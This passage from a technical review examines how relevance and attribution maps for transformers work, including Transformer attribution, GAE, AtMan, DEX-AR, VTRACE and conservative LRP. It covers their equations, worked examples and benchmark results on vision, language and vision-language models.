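where ∇A holds the gradients, R holds the relevance, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. In rollout, the plain attention weights take the place of the product.

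The gradient shows whether a slightly larger attention weight would raise or lower the class score. If one head has a gradient of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.2 for some patch, their product is 0.1. If a second head has a gradient of −0.4 and the same relevance, their product is −0.08, which counts as zero. The average over the two heads is then 0.05.

The printed equation does not make clear whether negative values are removed before or after averaging. Averaging first would give 0.01 in this example. Towhee, a software library with a copy of the method's ViT code, removes the negative values first, so evidence against the class in one head can't cancel evidence for it in another. The same code has an option called "rollout", but it multiplies relevance matrices instead of attention matrices, so it is not Abnar and Zuidema's method.

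A further problem is that relevance can be negative after a matrix product, and a negative gradient times a negative relevance is positive. An attention weight therefore appears in the map as support for the class even when its gradient and relevance both indicate that it works against the class.

The identity matrix also has a different effect here than in rollout, where attention and the identity have equal weight in every row. In Transformer attribution, the relevance in one layer's attention matrices adds up to at most 0.5, spread over 465,708 entries in ViT-Base. Unless the gradients are large, the products are small next to the ones on the diagonal of I. For two layers with product matrices M₂ and M₁,

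(I + M₂)(I + M₁) = I + M₂ + M₁ + M₂M₁

and if the entries of M₂ and M₁ are around 0.01, each step in M₂M₁ contributes only around 0.0001. The final map would then be close to the sum of the [CLS] rows of all the layers. Routes from [CLS] through one patch to another, which rollout was designed to trace, would have little influence. Chefer and colleagues don't report the typical size of the entries, so it isn't clear how closely real maps fit this description.

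### Whether the map conserves relevance

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* emphasises that its formulation maintains the total relevance across layers. The propagation rules do maintain this total, but most of the steps that follow do not preserve it. Multiplying by the gradient rescales each entry by a different amount. Removing the negative products raises the total, averaging over the heads divides it by the number of heads, and adding the identity matrix increases it by 197 in every layer of ViT-Base. The last step drops the [CLS] token's score for itself.

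The patch scores in the final map have no fixed total, so a score of 0.02 doesn't mean that a patch supplied 2% of the class score, and equally bright patches in two photographs may not have mattered equally. In Montavon and colleagues' terms, the map is positive (no score is negative) but not conservative (the scores need not add up to the class score).

This doesn't make the ranking of the patches wrong, but the conservation proofs don't establish how good the final map is, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

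### Results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues compared six methods on ViT-Base: raw attention, rollout, their adaptation of Grad-CAM, full LRP, partial LRP and their own method. Full LRP propagates relevance to the pixels with the older, positive-only rule and without rescaling. Partial LRP stops early, as Voita and colleagues did, and displays the relevance of the last layer's attention matrices. They left out methods that repeatedly change the input or estimate Shapley values, because these were too slow to run on 50,000 images.

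The perturbation results are areas under the accuracy curve, and the last three columns measure agreement with human outlines of objects from 445 categories. All figures are percentages, and the maps explain the class that the model predicted:

| Method | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Pixel accuracy | Mean average precision | Intersection over union |
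|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| Full LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Transformer attribution has the best result in every column. In positive perturbation it beats partial LRP, the next best method, by 2.61 points and rollout by 3.02, but in negative perturbation it beats rollout by only 1.06. Chefer and colleagues describe the margin as large in both tests, which is hard to justify for the negative one. The 1.06-point lead is probably not due to chance, since the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. But its small size suggests that rollout is almost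 as good at finding patches the model doesn't need, and that transformer attribution is better mainly at finding the patches that matter most.

Full LRP did surprisingly badly. A random ranking gives about the same area in both perturbation tests, and full LRP's two areas differ by only 1.55 points, compared with 37.13 for Transformer attribution. Its pixel accuracy of 51.09% is also close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of this may come from the form of the map rather than its ranking. Full LRP scores individual pixels, so the test masks scattered dots across the image, while the other methods score whole patches, so the test removes larger connected areas. Partial LRP also scores patches and avoids propagation through eleven more layers, and it is competitive with rollout.

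In segmentation, transformer attribution beats rollout by 6.53 points in intersection over union but by only 1.27 in mean average precision. Unlike mean average precision, intersection over union depends on a threshold, which is set at the map's mean. Part of the larger gain may therefore reflect where the mean falls in each method's maps.

Chefer and colleagues repeated the perturbation tests with maps for each image's true class instead of its predicted class. Transformer attribution improved from 54.16 to 55.04 in the negative test and from 17.03 to 16.04 in the positive test. Grad-CAM improved by about half a point in each test. The two maps are identical when the model classifies an image correctly, so these gains come entirely from misclassified images.

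Partial LRP gave the same results for both classes, and the results for full LRP changed by at most 0.01, so both methods are class-agnostic in practice. Discarding negative contributions may be one reason, since the basic rule did produce different maps for different digits. Earlier researchers handled this by contrasting the LRP result for one class with the results for all the others. Transformer attribution doesn't need this step, probably because it uses gradients.

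The most direct evidence that the method is class-specific comes from photographs that each show two kinds of animal, such as a dog and a cat or an elephant and a zebra. Transformer attribution highlighted the animal that matched the chosen class. Among the other methods, only Grad-CAM produced maps that changed with the class, and Chefer and colleagues found those maps unconvincing. They did not measure class separation on a larger set of two-object images, so the examples show that the method can separate classes but not how reliably.

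### Results on film reviews

For text, Chefer and colleagues trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 200 for testing. For each method, they took the highest-scoring tokens, from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, and compared them with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected tokens that lie in a marked passage with the share of marked tokens that were selected.

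Transformer attribution scored highest for every number of tokens selected. All methods scored low, at roughly 0.25 or less, partly because of the test's design. If people marked 200 tokens in a review, even a perfect selection of 20 would contain only a tenth of them and score about 0.18.

The test also favors maps that highlight positive and negative words alike, because people marked whole sentences, which often contain both praise and criticism. Chefer and colleagues point out that this helps partial LRP, which highlights both kinds of word. A map that picks out only the words supporting the verdict would be more informative but could score lower. Their own method therefore won despite a disadvantage, although the comparison doesn't show how large it was.

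In the individual heatmaps, rollout failed by putting most of its score on the separator token [SEP]. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT attends strongly to [SEP] but receives little from it. Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite verdict. Transformer attribution could highlight the evidence for either side of a review. In one odd but understandable result, BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and each piece supported a different verdict.

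### How much each part contributes

Transformer attribution combines relevance, gradients and a product over layers. Chefer and colleagues tested three reduced versions on ImageNet. One uses the attention weights in place of their gradients. The other two keep the gradient and the relevance but use only one layer, either the last layer or one close to the input.

| Version | Negative perturbation | Positive perturbation | Pixel accuracy | Mean average precision | Intersection over union |
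|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Attention instead of gradient | 52.88 | 18.23 | 77.66 | 85.66 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 | 78.32 | 85.25 | 59.93 |
| Early layer only | 37.42 | 27.33 | 60.30 | 73.63 | 39.06 |

Without the gradient, intersection over union falls by about two points and both perturbation results get worse by a little over one point. Using only the last layer gives about the same results as removing the gradient. Both reduced versions still beat rollout in positive perturbation and intersection over union, but they score slightly below rollout's 53.10 in negative perturbation, where the method needs both the gradients and the earlier layers to beat rollout.

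The score of 59.93 for the last layer is striking because raw attention, partial LRP and Grad-CAM all use the same layer. Put in order, their results for intersection over union give a rough idea of where the improvement comes from:

- Raw attention in the last layer scores 46.37.
- Replacing the attention weights with their relevance (partial LRP) gives 57.94.
- Multiplying relevance by the gradient, with the new propagation rules, gives 59.93.
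- Adding the other eleven layers gives 61.95.

About three quarters of the total gain comes from using relevance instead of attention. The gradient and the earlier layers each add about two points. The third step both changes the propagation rules and adds the gradient, so their effects can't be separated. Chefer and colleagues conclude that their advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients, and the comparison within the last layer supports this.

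The small contribution of the earlier layers is harder to interpret. The last layer's attention may already contain most of what a coarse 14 by 14 map can show. The contribution could also be small because the identity matrix outweighs everything else in each layer, so that the product traces little information between patches. The early layer's poor result doesn't show which explanation is right, because at that depth the [CLS] row shows only what [CLS] itself reads from the patches, and most of the image processing happens in the patch tokens.

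None of the ablations removes the rescaling of residual connections and matrix products, although the paper's proofs concern that step. The published results therefore don't show whether a version without it would be numerically unstable or produce nearly the same maps. Full LRP lacks the rescaling and performs badly, but this can't be attributed to the missing rescaling alone, because full LRP also applies a different rule to linear layers, doesn't use gradients, and maps relevance to individual pixels.

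The ablations also leave out a version that multiplies gradients by attention weights without using relevance. Serrano and Smith had already found a similar product useful for ranking words. This version would be far simpler to compute, because LRP needs a separate backward rule for every type of layer. Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP in their second method and built it on the product of gradients and attention weights.

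## Relevance maps for vision-language and encoder-decoder models

Rollout and Transformer attribution both multiply together one square matrix from each layer. This works for ViT because all of its attention is among the same 197 tokens. In LXMERT, image content reaches the words only through co-attention, whose matrices are rectangular. For a question of 12 words and a picture with 36 objects, the matrix is 12 by 36, and neither method has a rule for handling it. Multiplying the 12 by 12 matrices for attention among the words gives another 12 by 12 matrix, which has no column for any part of the image.

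A co-attention matrix on its own has the same shortcomings as raw attention. It shows which objects a word attends to in one layer, but not what those objects' vectors already contained, or through which words the information later reached [CLS]. Chefer and colleagues designed their second method, generic attention explainability (GAE), to track both.

### Four relevance matrices

For a model with text tokens (t) and image tokens (i), GAE keeps four matrices. Each row stands for a token in the current layer and each column for an input token.

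| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rᵗᵗ | Text | Text | Identity |
| Rⁱⁱ | Image | Image | Identity |
| Rᵗⁱ | Text | Image | Zeros |
| Rⁱᵗ | Image | Text | Zeros |

Before the first attention layer, every token contains only its own content, and neither modality contains anything from the other. GAE then goes through the attention layers from the input upward and updates the matrices at each one. It first combines the heads of the layer into a single matrix:

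Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

This is the formula from Transformer attribution, with the attention weights A in place of LRP relevance. For question answering, ∇A is the gradient of the chosen answer's score.

The gradient brings in information that raw attention omits. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, derive that the gradient for the attention weight from token m to token n is

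∂(score)/∂A(m,n) = value(n) · ∂(score)/∂output(m)

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A large weight on a short value vector therefore counts for little, which deals with the fault that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. A value vector that lowers the answer's score has a negative gradient, so GAE discards it.

When text tokens attend to each other, GAE makes two updates:

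new Rᵗᵗ = Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rᵗᵗ

new Rᵗⁱ = Rᵗⁱ + Ā Rᵗⁱ

The update of Rᵗᵗ is a rollout step without the halving. The update of Rᵗⁱ accounts for image content that a word took in earlier, some of which passes to any token that attends to the word.

When text tokens read from image tokens through co-attention, the updates are

new Rᵗⁱ = Rᵗⁱ + (Nᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā Nⁱⁱ

new Rᵗᵗ = Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rⁱᵗ

The update of Rᵗᵗ accounts for text content that had passed into the image tokens and now returns to the text. Nᵗᵗ and Nⁱⁱ are normalised versions of Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ. The rules for image tokens are the same with t and i exchanged.

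To normalise a matrix, GAE subtracts the identity, which leaves only what attention has added. It then divides each row by its sum and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues do this because multiplying by gradients makes the added part small. If a row has 1 for the token itself and a total of 0.01 that came from other tokens, the other tokens hardly count. After normalisation, both parts have a weight of 1. However, the row no longer shows how much came from other tokens, because totals of 0.001 and 0.5 both become 1. GAE normalises only in this update, so in a model with self-attention alone, the identity can still outweigh everything else, as it can in Transformer attribution.

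Apart from the update that contains N, GAE is equivalent to a rollout over all the tokens together. One could put LXMERT's 12 words and 36 objects in a single list and give each layer a 48 by 48 matrix, with zeros wherever no attention takes place. Adding the identity to each matrix and multiplying the results would produce the same updates, except that co-attention would add ĀRⁱⁱ, rather than (Nᵗᵗ)ᵀĀNⁱⁱ, to Rᵗⁱ.

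### A case with two words and two regions

Suppose the text tokens are [CLS] and "dog", and the image has two regions. In earlier layers, attention has mixed information from "dog" into [CLS] but has added nothing to "dog". The normalised matrix Nᵗᵗ has the rows (1, 1) for [CLS] and (0, 1) for "dog". A row to which attention has added nothing can't be rescaled, so it keeps only its 1 from the identity. Attention has not mixed information between the image regions, so Nⁱⁱ is the identity.

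In the co-attention layer, [CLS] reads from region 1 with a gradient-weighted value of 0.1, and "dog" reads from region 2 with a value of 0.3. Ā therefore has the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3). Transposing Nᵗᵗ gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the rows of Rᵗⁱ become

[CLS] = 1 × (0.1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0.3) = (0.1, 0)

"dog" = 1 × (0.1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.3) = (0.1, 0.3)

In a later self-attention layer, [CLS] reads from "dog" with a value of 0.5:

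[CLS] = (0.1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.1, 0.3) = (0.15, 0.15)

Region 2 now has the same relevance as region 1, although [CLS] never attended to region 2. Its content reached [CLS] through "dog", so a map of the [CLS] row of the co-attention matrix would not have shown it.

However, the 0.1 in the row for "dog" is odd, because "dog" never read from region 1. The transposed matrix puts it there because [CLS], which contains some of "dog", read from region 1, but this doesn't change the vector for "dog". If the rule left out (Nᵗᵗ)ᵀ, the row for "dog" would be (0, 0.3) and [CLS] would end with (0.1, 0.15), so region 2 would be ahead of region 1 instead of level with it. Keeping the matrix but not transposing it would give [CLS] a score of 0.3 for region 2 immediately after co-attention, before it could have received anything from that region.

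Chefer and colleagues justify including both normalised matrices by noting that earlier layers have already mixed the tokens within each modality. This is a good reason to include Nⁱⁱ, because a word that attends to a region also receives the information that region took from other regions. It is a weaker reason to include Nᵗᵗ, because the co-attention weights already reflect how earlier mixing among the words affects which regions they attend to.

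### The rules for each model

| Model | Updates | Row that gives the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Self-attention only, in one matrix for words and regions together | The token that the classifier uses |
| LXMERT | All the updates, for words and for objects | [CLS] in Rᵗᵗ for the words and in Rᵗⁱ for the objects |
| DETR | Self-attention in the encoder and decoder, and co-attention from the object queries to the image | The query that produced the detection, in the query-image matrix |

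VisualBERT needs only one relevance matrix. LXMERT needs all four, although an explanation displays rows from only two of them. DETR needs three because its image tokens never attend to the object queries, so there is no matrix for that direction and the image tokens carry no query information back to the queries.

GAE is much easier to implement than Transformer attribution because it only requires recording the attention weights and their gradients. Transformer attribution uses LRP, which requires a custom version of every layer in the network.

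### Removing words and image regions

Chefer and colleagues tested GAE on LXMERT and VisualBERT with their perturbation test for question answering, which removes either word or image tokens from 10,000 examples. The areas under the accuracy curve for LXMERT were:

| Method | Image, negative (higher is better) | Image, positive (lower) | Text, negative (higher) | Text, positive (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
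| GAE | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

GAE leads Transformer attribution by 1.78 and 1.65 points for images, but by less than half a point for text. A larger lead for images is expected, since only the image map depends on co-attention. Transformer attribution had no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues gave it only the last co-attention layer. The result is therefore evidence for combining the layers, and doesn't count against Transformer attribution in the models it was built for.

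Rollout did worse than a random order at ranking the words. Its area under the curve was smaller in the negative test than in the positive one, so removing the words it ranked lowest affected LXMERT more than removing those it ranked highest.

On VisualBERT, GAE and Transformer attribution scored almost the same for image tokens, with 68.40 and 68.19 in the negative test, where higher is better, and 49.90 and 49.39 in the positive test, where lower is better. Chefer and colleagues write that GAE outperforms all the other methods on this model, but it is slightly behind in the positive image test. Its lead on words is larger, with 52.79 against 49.68 in the negative test and 31.66 against 33.91 in the positive test.

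The supplement by Chefer and colleagues also tests simplified versions of GAE on LXMERT. Without normalisation, the image results were 62.49 in the negative test and 50.60 in the positive test. When co-attention added Ā to Rᵗⁱ without either normalised matrix, the results were 62.18 and 50.57. Both versions are slightly worse than full GAE in the negative test and slightly better in the positive test, so the elaborate co-attention rule makes little difference here. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to LXMERT's input, which consists of only 36 regions after a filter removes overlapping ones. Every version usually ranks the same region first, and that region is often enough to answer the question.

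### Object masks from DETR

Chefer and colleagues tested GAE on DETR by turning GAE's heatmaps into object masks for the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset. DETR had been trained only to predict bounding boxes and object classes. For each query with a class probability above 50%, the researchers took its row of relevance scores and separated the object from the background with Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold from the distribution of the scores.

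A mask normally has to reach an intersection over union of 0.5 with the human outline to count as correct. Chefer and colleagues lowered this to 0.2 and left out small objects, explaining that heatmaps often have holes and that a mask can't be better than the box it belongs to. At 0.2, a mask half the size of the object can count as correct even if only half of the mask lies on the object. With a stricter threshold, the older methods were only slightly better than chance, and GAE was two to three times better than chance.

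| Method | Average precision | Medium objects | Large objects | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| GAE | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

GAE is far ahead, especially on large objects. In ablations, its average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.7 without normalisation, and to 11.5 when co-attention only added Ā. The second change stops tracing content back through the encoder and treats each encoder token as if it held only the content at its own image position. That version still beats Transformer attribution by 4.3 points, which suggests that most of GAE's advantage comes from combining the decoder's layers, more than from tracing content through the encoder. When each update replaced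 the old matrix instead of adding to it, average precision fell to 0.1.

This test measures agreement with human outlines, and Chefer and colleagues report no perturbation test of faithfulness for DETR. Carion and colleagues found that DETR's decoder attends mostly to extremities such as heads and legs. If DETR does base its decisions on those parts, a faithful map would highlight them and leave out the middle of the animal, which would lower its score. We therefore can't judge whether the maps are faithful from their low absolute scores or their large lead.

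### Why LRP turned out to be unnecessary

For a model with self-attention alone, GAE differs from Transformer attribution only in multiplying the gradient by plain attention instead of LRP relevance. The ablations of Transformer attribution had not included this comparison. On ViT-Base, GAE did slightly better than Transformer attribution in negative perturbation (54.61 against 54.16, where higher is better) and slightly worse in positive perturbation (17.32 against 17.03, where lower is better). The same was true for maps of the true class, with scores of 55.67 against 55.04 in negative perturbation and 16.72 against 16.04 in positive perturbation.

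Chefer and colleagues also tested GAE on LXMERT with LRP added back. The negative image score fell from 63.24 to 62.41, the positive one stayed at 51.10, and the text scores changed by less than half a point. On VisualBERT's words, GAE beat Transformer attribution by two to three points, although the only difference between the two methods was that GAE didn't use LRP. They concluded that LRP isn't worth implementing, and their results support this.

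Removing the gradient does more harm than removing LRP. In the earlier ablation on ViT, replacing the gradient with attention while keeping LRP worsened the results by more than a point in each perturbation test. The formulas suggest a reason. The LRP relevance of an attention weight is the weight times a factor that depends on the value vector and the layers above. The gradient already depends on both, so LRP mostly repeats information contained in the product of gradient and attention. This argument applies only to LRP as a way to weight attention. Propagating relevance all the way to the input, which later versions of LRP attempt with better rules, may still be useful.

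### Explaining a match between image and caption

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and scores a match by the cosine similarity of their final vectors. The two encoders never attend to each other, so GAE needs only its self-attention rule, applied in each encoder separately. The explanation starts from the similarity score and uses the [CLS] row of the relevance map for the image and the end-of-sentence token's row for the text. Ecosyste.ms lists a CLIP notebook in the official GAE code, along with notebooks for LXMERT, DETR and ViT.

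The caption can influence the image map only through the gradient, because the image encoder's attention weights are the same for every caption.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, found the resulting maps confusing and not very faithful. They suspect that the cause is CLIP's sparse attention, in which a few patches receive nearly all the weight. In their own method, the score of patch n in the last layer is

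score(n) = w(n) × sum over c of g(c) × v(n,c)

where v(n,c) is component c of the patch's value vector and g(c) is the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the same component of the attention output for [CLS]. The weight w(n) replaces the softmax weight. It is the cosine similarity of the [CLS] query and the patch's key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

This replacement can change the weights greatly. If three patches have keys of equal length and attention scores of 8, 4 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, whereas the rescaled similarities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The second patch gets half the weight of the first in the explanation, although [CLS] barely attends to it. The map may look fuller, but it overstates how much [CLS] attends to some patches.

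Cui and Fan prove that the sum in this formula equals the gradient of the attention weight from [CLS] to the patch. Grad-ECLIP therefore uses the same gradient as GAE and mainly differs in what it multiplies the gradient by. When Cui and Fan computed the scores both ways for 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, the results were nearly identical. They also object that Grad-ECLIP treats all the heads of a layer as a single head, so it explains an altered model instead of the original. Their proof holds, but they have a stake in the dispute, since they develop attention-based methods and wrote the paper after reviewers kept asking for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP.

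### The memory problem in generative models

Many newer vision-language models convert an image into tokens, put them in the same sequence as the user's question, and generate an answer one token at a time. For models that do this using only self-attention, GAE's simplest rule is enough in principle, but memory can be an obstacle. A gradient-based method has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until it has computed the gradients. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) put the extra GPU memory at almost twice that of the forward pass, which they consider prohibitive for models in regular use.

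AtMan is an alternative that needs no gradients. It weakens the attention to one input token in every layer and head, runs the model again, and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the output to explain, "burgers" received the highest score. A full map takes one forward pass per input token.

AtMan weakens a token by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1 before softmax. This reduces attention to the token if the score is positive but increases it if the score is negative, because a score of −3, for example, becomes −0.3.

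An object in an image usually covers several patches, so weakening a single patch may change the model's output little. Blank-out scores have the same problem with redundant words. To address this in images, AtMan also weakens patches whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the chosen patch. This is a reasonable remedy, although it assumes that similar patches carry the same evidence.

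Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with Transformer attribution but not with GAE; both of those methods need gradients. On questions about short texts, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7 and Transformer attribution had 72.7. On 27,871 photographs with object outlines, AtMan scored 65.5 and Transformer attribution scored 58.3. The outlined objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a random ranking would probably have scored about 56. Transformer attribution was therefore hardly better than chance on this test, and AtMan was only moderately better.

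AtMan's advantage in memory is more convincing. On a single GPU with 80 GB, it used little more memory than an ordinary forward pass. Transformer attribution could not run on a 34-billion-parameter model under the same limit, even after Deiseroth and colleagues reduced its memory use. However, AtMan took one to three seconds to explain an image of 144 tokens, roughly ten times as long as Transformer attribution on the models that both could run.

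*FastRM* (2024) reduces computation in another way, by training an additional module to predict the relevance maps that a gradient-based method would produce. This avoids computing gradients for each new answer. However, because the module is trained to imitate existing maps, it will probably reproduce their faults and add errors of its own.

### Explaining an answer of many words

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) says that older methods don't apply directly to free-form answers, partly because a generated answer has an output to explain for every token, whereas a classifier has only one. It adds that some models use several image encoders or resolutions, which makes gradient-based methods hard to apply.

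Simple attention maps remain common. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and January 2024 and found that attention-based techniques were the most common way to explain multimodal models. They also found that these techniques often fail to capture interactions between modalities, and that most researchers evaluated explanations unsystematically. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes plotting the attention from generated words to image tokens as a common diagnostic.

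*DEX-AR* produces a separate map for each generated token. At every layer, it applies the model's output layer to the intermediate vector, which gives a provisional score for the chosen word. It then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention weights and keeps the entries that lead from the current token to the image. Each head gets the weight

head weight = max(0, largest gradient on the image − largest gradient on the text)

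and the map is the weighted sum over all heads and layers. A similar weight for each word reduces the influence of words such as "the" on the map for the whole answer.

The researchers tested these weights on LLaVA-1.5 with sentences such as "I see a … as well as a …", where they knew which words named objects. The share of the explanation inside the annotated regions was 45% without weighting, 63% with head weights, 93% with word weights and 95% with both. The word weights helped more, although fixed phrases are probably easier to recognise as filler than the wording of a free answer. The head weights can also discard useful evidence. A head with a largest gradient of 0.5 on the image and 0.6 on the text gets a weight of zero, while a head with 0.1 and 0 is kept. DEX-AR took 0.71 seconds per image on this model, compared with 6.20 for GAE.

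DEX-AR measures only what the current token gets directly from the image. Image content can also reach the token through other words, as with [CLS] and "dog", and a long answer has many such words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied this in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one example, an officer's cap was the decisive evidence, and it influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". When they counted only direct contributions, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

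Their method, VTRACE, first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one. It compares the source token's weighted value vector with the total update that the later token receives, after subtracting the average value vector of the source's modality. With these estimates in a matrix W, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the total over all paths is

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

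The powers of W cover paths of one, two, three or more steps, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. For example, with γ = 1, a direct contribution of 0.05 and a single two-step path with contributions of 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. The sum is finite because a token can contribute only to later tokens.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE by restoring tokens in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the original response became likely again. In their ablation study, which ranked image and text tokens together, the full method scored 0.610 and a version that counted only direct contributions scored 0.470. For about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation, needed 87 GB.

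But VTRACE lacks two useful features of GAE. First, it averages the direct contributions over layers, so the order of the layers is lost. The total therefore includes impossible paths, in which a token passes on information in a lower layer that it received only in a higher one. Second, it doesn't use the gradient of an answer's score, so one can choose which position in the response to explain, but the ranking of the image patches would be the same for any word at that position.

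### Comparing image and text scores

Ranking image and text tokens together requires scores on the same scale. Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods rank text too high. For a question about how many dogs were in a picture, neither of the two methods they examined ranked any image patch among its top ten tokens.

VTRACE corrects the scale by masking the whole image, the whole prompt, or both, and then computing the Shapley value of each modality. Suppose the log-probability of the response falls by 2 without the image, by 3 without the prompt and by 4 without either. The values are then

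image = ½ × (2 + 4 − 3) = 1.5

text = ½ × (3 + 4 − 2) = 2.5

VTRACE would rescale the image scores to 1.5 / 4, or 37.5%, of the total, without changing the ranking within each modality. This correction raised the joint score only from 0.602 to 0.610. Part of that gain is expected, because both the correction and the test measure how masking changes the likelihood of the response.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses integrated gradients to measure how much the image and text each contribute to the output. The method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. The baseline here is a black image and a prompt with its text replaced by padding. The signed scores of all tokens sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs, a property similar to conservation in LRP. The paper then takes absolute values before computing each modality's share, which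 removes this property. If the image contributes +3 and the text −2, the output rises by 1, but the reported shares would be 60% and 40%, even though the text lowered the output.

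## Later repairs to relevance propagation

GAE weights attention without layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and loses little by omitting it. But LRP was originally designed to divide a class score among the inputs themselves, and GAE's results don't show whether LRP can do that in a transformer. From 2022, several groups returned to this problem, first asking where relevance is lost or multiplied as it passes from the output back to the inputs.

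### How attention and LayerNorm break conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed a simple method called gradient × input. Lior Wolf, who worked on both of Chefer and colleagues' methods, was one of the authors. The relevance of an input x for a class score f is

R(x) = x × ∂f/∂x

In a linear layer without a bias, gradient × input gives the same shares as the basic LRP rule. One can therefore treat it as a form of LRP and check whether each layer preserves the total relevance. Ali and colleagues found two transformer components that do not.

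The first is the attention head. Let x be the tokens that supply the keys and values, x′ the tokens that supply the queries, y the outputs, and q the attention scores before softmax. Then

sum of R(x) + sum of R(x′) = sum of R(y) + 2 × sum over j of Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Covⱼ is the covariance between scores and token contents, weighted by the attention that output j gives to each token. The inputs receive the relevance of the outputs plus an extra term, which is usually nonzero because the scores are computed from the contents.

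The sum of gradient × input measures how the score changes when every input grows by the same small percentage. In an attention head, the queries and keys grow along with the contents, which makes attention sharper. This sharpening produces the extra term, which has a factor of 2 because queries and keys both grow.

Suppose each token is a single number, and one token attends to two others with contents 1 and 0. The attention scores are 1.10 and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 0.75. If that output is also the class score, its relevance is 0.75. Gradient × input assigns 0.96 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.21 to the querying token. These add up to about 1.16, which exceeds the output's relevance by over 50%.

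LayerNorm has the opposite effect:

sum of R(x) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) × sum of R(y)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total relevance passes through LayerNorm. Doubling every input to LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, so by this measure the inputs together contribute almost nothing. Individual inputs can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel. In ViT, a final LayerNorm comes just before the classifier, so the total almost vanishes before it reaches the last attention layer.

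### Holding two quantities constant

The repair is to treat the attention weights and the scale factor in LayerNorm as constants during the backward pass. Both components then become linear, and the basic LRP rule conserves relevance in them. For an attention head with weights p, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = sum over j of R(yⱼ) × xᵢp(i,j) / sum over k of xₖp(k,j)

In the example, the token with content 1 receives all of the 0.75. Ordinary gradient × input applies these rules, without separate code for them, if the software doesn't compute gradients through the two quantities. On short film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 without the repair and 0.016 for GAE.

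Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. A clear drawback, which rollout shares, is that the querying token gets no relevance for its role in determining the attention weights.

The repair is also incomplete. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions had no LRP rule for the activation function in the feed-forward block. With plain gradient × input, a GELU multiplies relevance by about 1.29 when its input is 1, and by about −0.53 when its input is −1, which reverses the sign of the relevance. Ali and colleagues observed small departures from conservation in their experiments but attributed them to biases.

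### Results on reviews and digits

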